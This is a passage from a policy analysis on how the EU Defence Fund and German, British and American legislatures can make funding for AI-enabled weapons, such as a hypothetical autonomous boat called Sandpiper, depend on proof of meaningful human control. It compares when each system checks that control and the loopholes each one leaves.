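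In May 2024 the European Network Against Arms Trade (ENAAT) asked the Commission for all documents on the ethical and legal review of 101 funded projects, according to ENAAT's published correspondence, *Ethics screening and assessments under the European Defence Fund*. The Commission treated this as a request for four general documents, one of them already public, and refused to release the other three. It released them in August after an appeal. Brunet describes them as essentially lists of treaties and references, and calls the self-assessments a box-ticking exercise.

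The regulation also keeps the list of outside experts secret. That may protect them from pressure, but the public cannot check whether an expert has ties to an applicant and has to trust the Commission to do so.

### When a project changes after the grant

EU budget rules let the Commission suspend payments, reduce a grant or recover money if a recipient seriously breaches the grant agreement. The Commission can therefore use these powers to enforce a condition on human control, but only if the agreement contains that condition and the Commission learns of a serious breach.

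The regulation itself expressly requires repayment only when a recipient transfers results outside the EU and its partner countries in a way that harms European security interests or the Fund's objectives. Companies must also tell the Commission about changes that put their eligibility in doubt. But that duty appears in the article on eligibility, so the boatbuilders could argue that it covers a new owner and not a new way of attacking.

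In 2018 the Greens and Social Democrats in the European Parliament wanted the Commission to be able to reject a project on ethical grounds even after approving it, according to Agence Europe's *European Defence Fund, European Parliament ready for negotiations with Council*. The ethics article in the final law mentions only the rejection of proposals.

A later check would be useful because the self-assessment can be about four years old by the time a project ends. The Commission usually signs grants by the end of the year after it opens a call, and projects last about three years on average. In that time engineers could retrain Sandpiper's recognition software dozens of times.

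The companies might also develop the forbidden part without EU money. The Fund normally pays up to 20% of the cost of a prototype and up to 80% of the cost of testing it, with bonuses for some projects. If the boat cost €50 million to build and €10 million to test, the EU would pay up to €18 million of the €60 million before bonuses. A national government could then pay for an uncontrolled attack mode as a separate project, since the ban covers only EU money. The high rate for testing is still a good idea because it gives the companies a reason to test more.

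The Commission must report to the Parliament every year on the Fund's progress, but the indicators in the regulation count outputs such as participants, patents and jobs, and none measures human control. The Parliament could also ask how many weapons projects the Commission cleared, changed and refused.

The Fund runs until the end of 2027. An amendment in December 2025 opened it to Ukraine and left the ban unchanged. The ban does not cover other EU programmes, including the one that the European Union's *EDIP Regulation* (2025) set up to improve the supply of defence products. That programme's own rules determine whether its money can pay for such weapons.

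Belgium has adopted similar wording for its national defence research. A 2026 application form from the science policy office, BELSPO, asks whether a weapon allows meaningful human control over "selection or engagement" decisions. The EU text has "and" instead of "or", so a Belgian applicant could perhaps answer yes if people controlled only selection or only engagement.

### Germany's vote on each large contract

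In Germany, the defence ministry submits contracts worth more than €25 million to the budget committee of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, and can sign them once the committee approves. When the committee approved about €4 billion for the Arrow air defence system, it had received 40 such proposals that year, worth more than €26 billion, according to the German Ministry of Defence's *Haushaltsausschuss genehmigt Beschaffungs- und Entwicklungsprojekte in Höhe von über 4,4 Milliarden Euro*. The US Supreme Court's ruling in *Chadha* rules out giving a congressional committee a binding vote of this kind.

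In February 2026 the committee approved loitering munitions from two German companies, Helsing and Stark Defence, for a German brigade in Lithuania. Each framework agreement lasts seven years and starts with an order of about €269 million, according to DroneXL (2026). The German news agency dpa reported in *Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* (2026) that the ministry plans to buy tens of thousands of the weapons in total.

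The committee capped each contract at €1 billion, and the ministry needs another vote to exceed that, according to Security.Table's *Bundestag’s Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026). DroneXL instead describes a limit of €2 billion on the two contracts together. Under a combined limit, the ministry could order €1.7 billion of munitions from one company without a new vote, as long as it ordered nothing more from the other. The committee also required the ministry to report to parliament on future spending.

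The reported conditions concern money, reporting and whether the munitions meet the armed forces' technical requirements. None concerns human control, though the committee's full decision may contain terms that the press did not report. In the committee's discussion, the Greens raised the American investor Peter Thiel's stake in Stark, according to Grosswald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement*.

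The committee could have required evidence about human control without a new law. According to Calibre Defence, the armed forces had already bought munitions from two makers for trials and were due to evaluate those trials by the end of 2025. Members could have asked how often crews in the trials stopped an attack on the wrong target, and made the next order depend on the answer.

However, members can judge contracts only on the information the ministry gives them. Before a later vote on a third supplier, Rheinmetall, they had not yet received prices or quantities, according to the left-wing newspaper *junge Welt*, citing *Der Spiegel*. Members also have many contracts to examine. Most belong to the governing parties, which makes them reluctant to refuse their own minister.

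The €25 million threshold can let important changes to AI software go ahead without a committee vote. The committee would vote on an €80 million contract for Sandpipers, but probably not on a separate €5 million contract to retrain their software a year later, even though the second contract could do more to change which boats the Sandpipers attack. When it approves the purchase, the committee could require the ministry to return before any update that changes how the Sandpipers select targets.

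### Britain's broad totals

The British government asks the House of Commons each year for sums to cover the Ministry of Defence's running costs and investment. Only ministers can propose public spending. Members can vote to reduce a sum, but the government normally has a majority and gets what it asks for. Ministers then decide which weapons to buy. Sandpiper would be a tiny part of the total, and the Commons would not routinely vote on its contract.

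Parliament therefore depends mainly on committees, which question ministers and publish reports but cannot stop a purchase. The best-known inquiry into military AI came from the House of Lords, the unelected chamber, which cannot block the defence budget. Its committee on AI in weapon systems published *Proceed with Caution* in December 2023. The committee called on the government to ensure human control at every stage of a system's life, from design to deployment, according to *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) by the campaign group Drone Wars. The Lords also wanted Parliament to have a larger role in decisions about autonomous weapons, according to UK Parliament.

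The report contained 36 conclusions and recommendations, and the government replied in February 2024 in its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*. Ministers agreed that they should proceed with caution but argued that they already were. Critics thought the reply merely confirmed what the government had already decided to do, according to Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI*. The Lords debated the report that April. The committee could not force ministers to do more, because no funding depended on their reply.

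The British Ministry of Defence still sets the main rules itself, and ministers can change them without a parliamentary vote. Its 2022 AI policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which is as open to interpretation as the equivalent American phrase. JSP 936, a directive from November 2024, sets requirements for developing and using AI across the armed forces and makes named senior officers responsible for them.

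No British law makes defence money depend on a report about human control. The Commons Defence Committee can ask for evidence, and the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, can examine a programme. But they often do so after the ministry has signed the main contracts. The ministry can correct a bad rule quickly, as the Pentagon can with a directive. For a stronger check, the Commons could pass a law requiring ministers to publish test results before a weapon enters service.

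### Before the money or after it

The four systems place the duty to show human control at different points.

| | When someone must show human control | What happens if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| United States, with a fence | After Congress provides the money, but before the Pentagon can commit it | The fenced money stays frozen |
| European Defence Fund | Before the Commission signs the grant | The Commission can refuse the grant |
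| Germany | Before the contract, but only if the budget committee asks | The committee can refuse the contract |
| United Kingdom | At no fixed point tied to money | Committees can criticise the ministry |

Because the Commission checks proposals early, it can turn down an uncontrolled Sandpiper before anyone has built a boat or hired welders. But it has to judge the design from a description, so it would not discover that operators fail to stop the finished boat in 10 of 50 trials. An American fence on production money can require those trials, but by then the Navy has spent money on development and has a strong reason to want a favourable result.

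Germany's practice of approving a purchase in stages could combine the two. The committee could approve ten boats for testing and vote on the rest after seeing the results. But the limit on orders between votes would have to be low. Under the €1 billion limit for each munitions contract, the ministry can place further orders worth almost three times its existing ones before it needs another vote. If tests revealed a fault in the controls after those orders, thousands of the weapons could already be in Lithuania.
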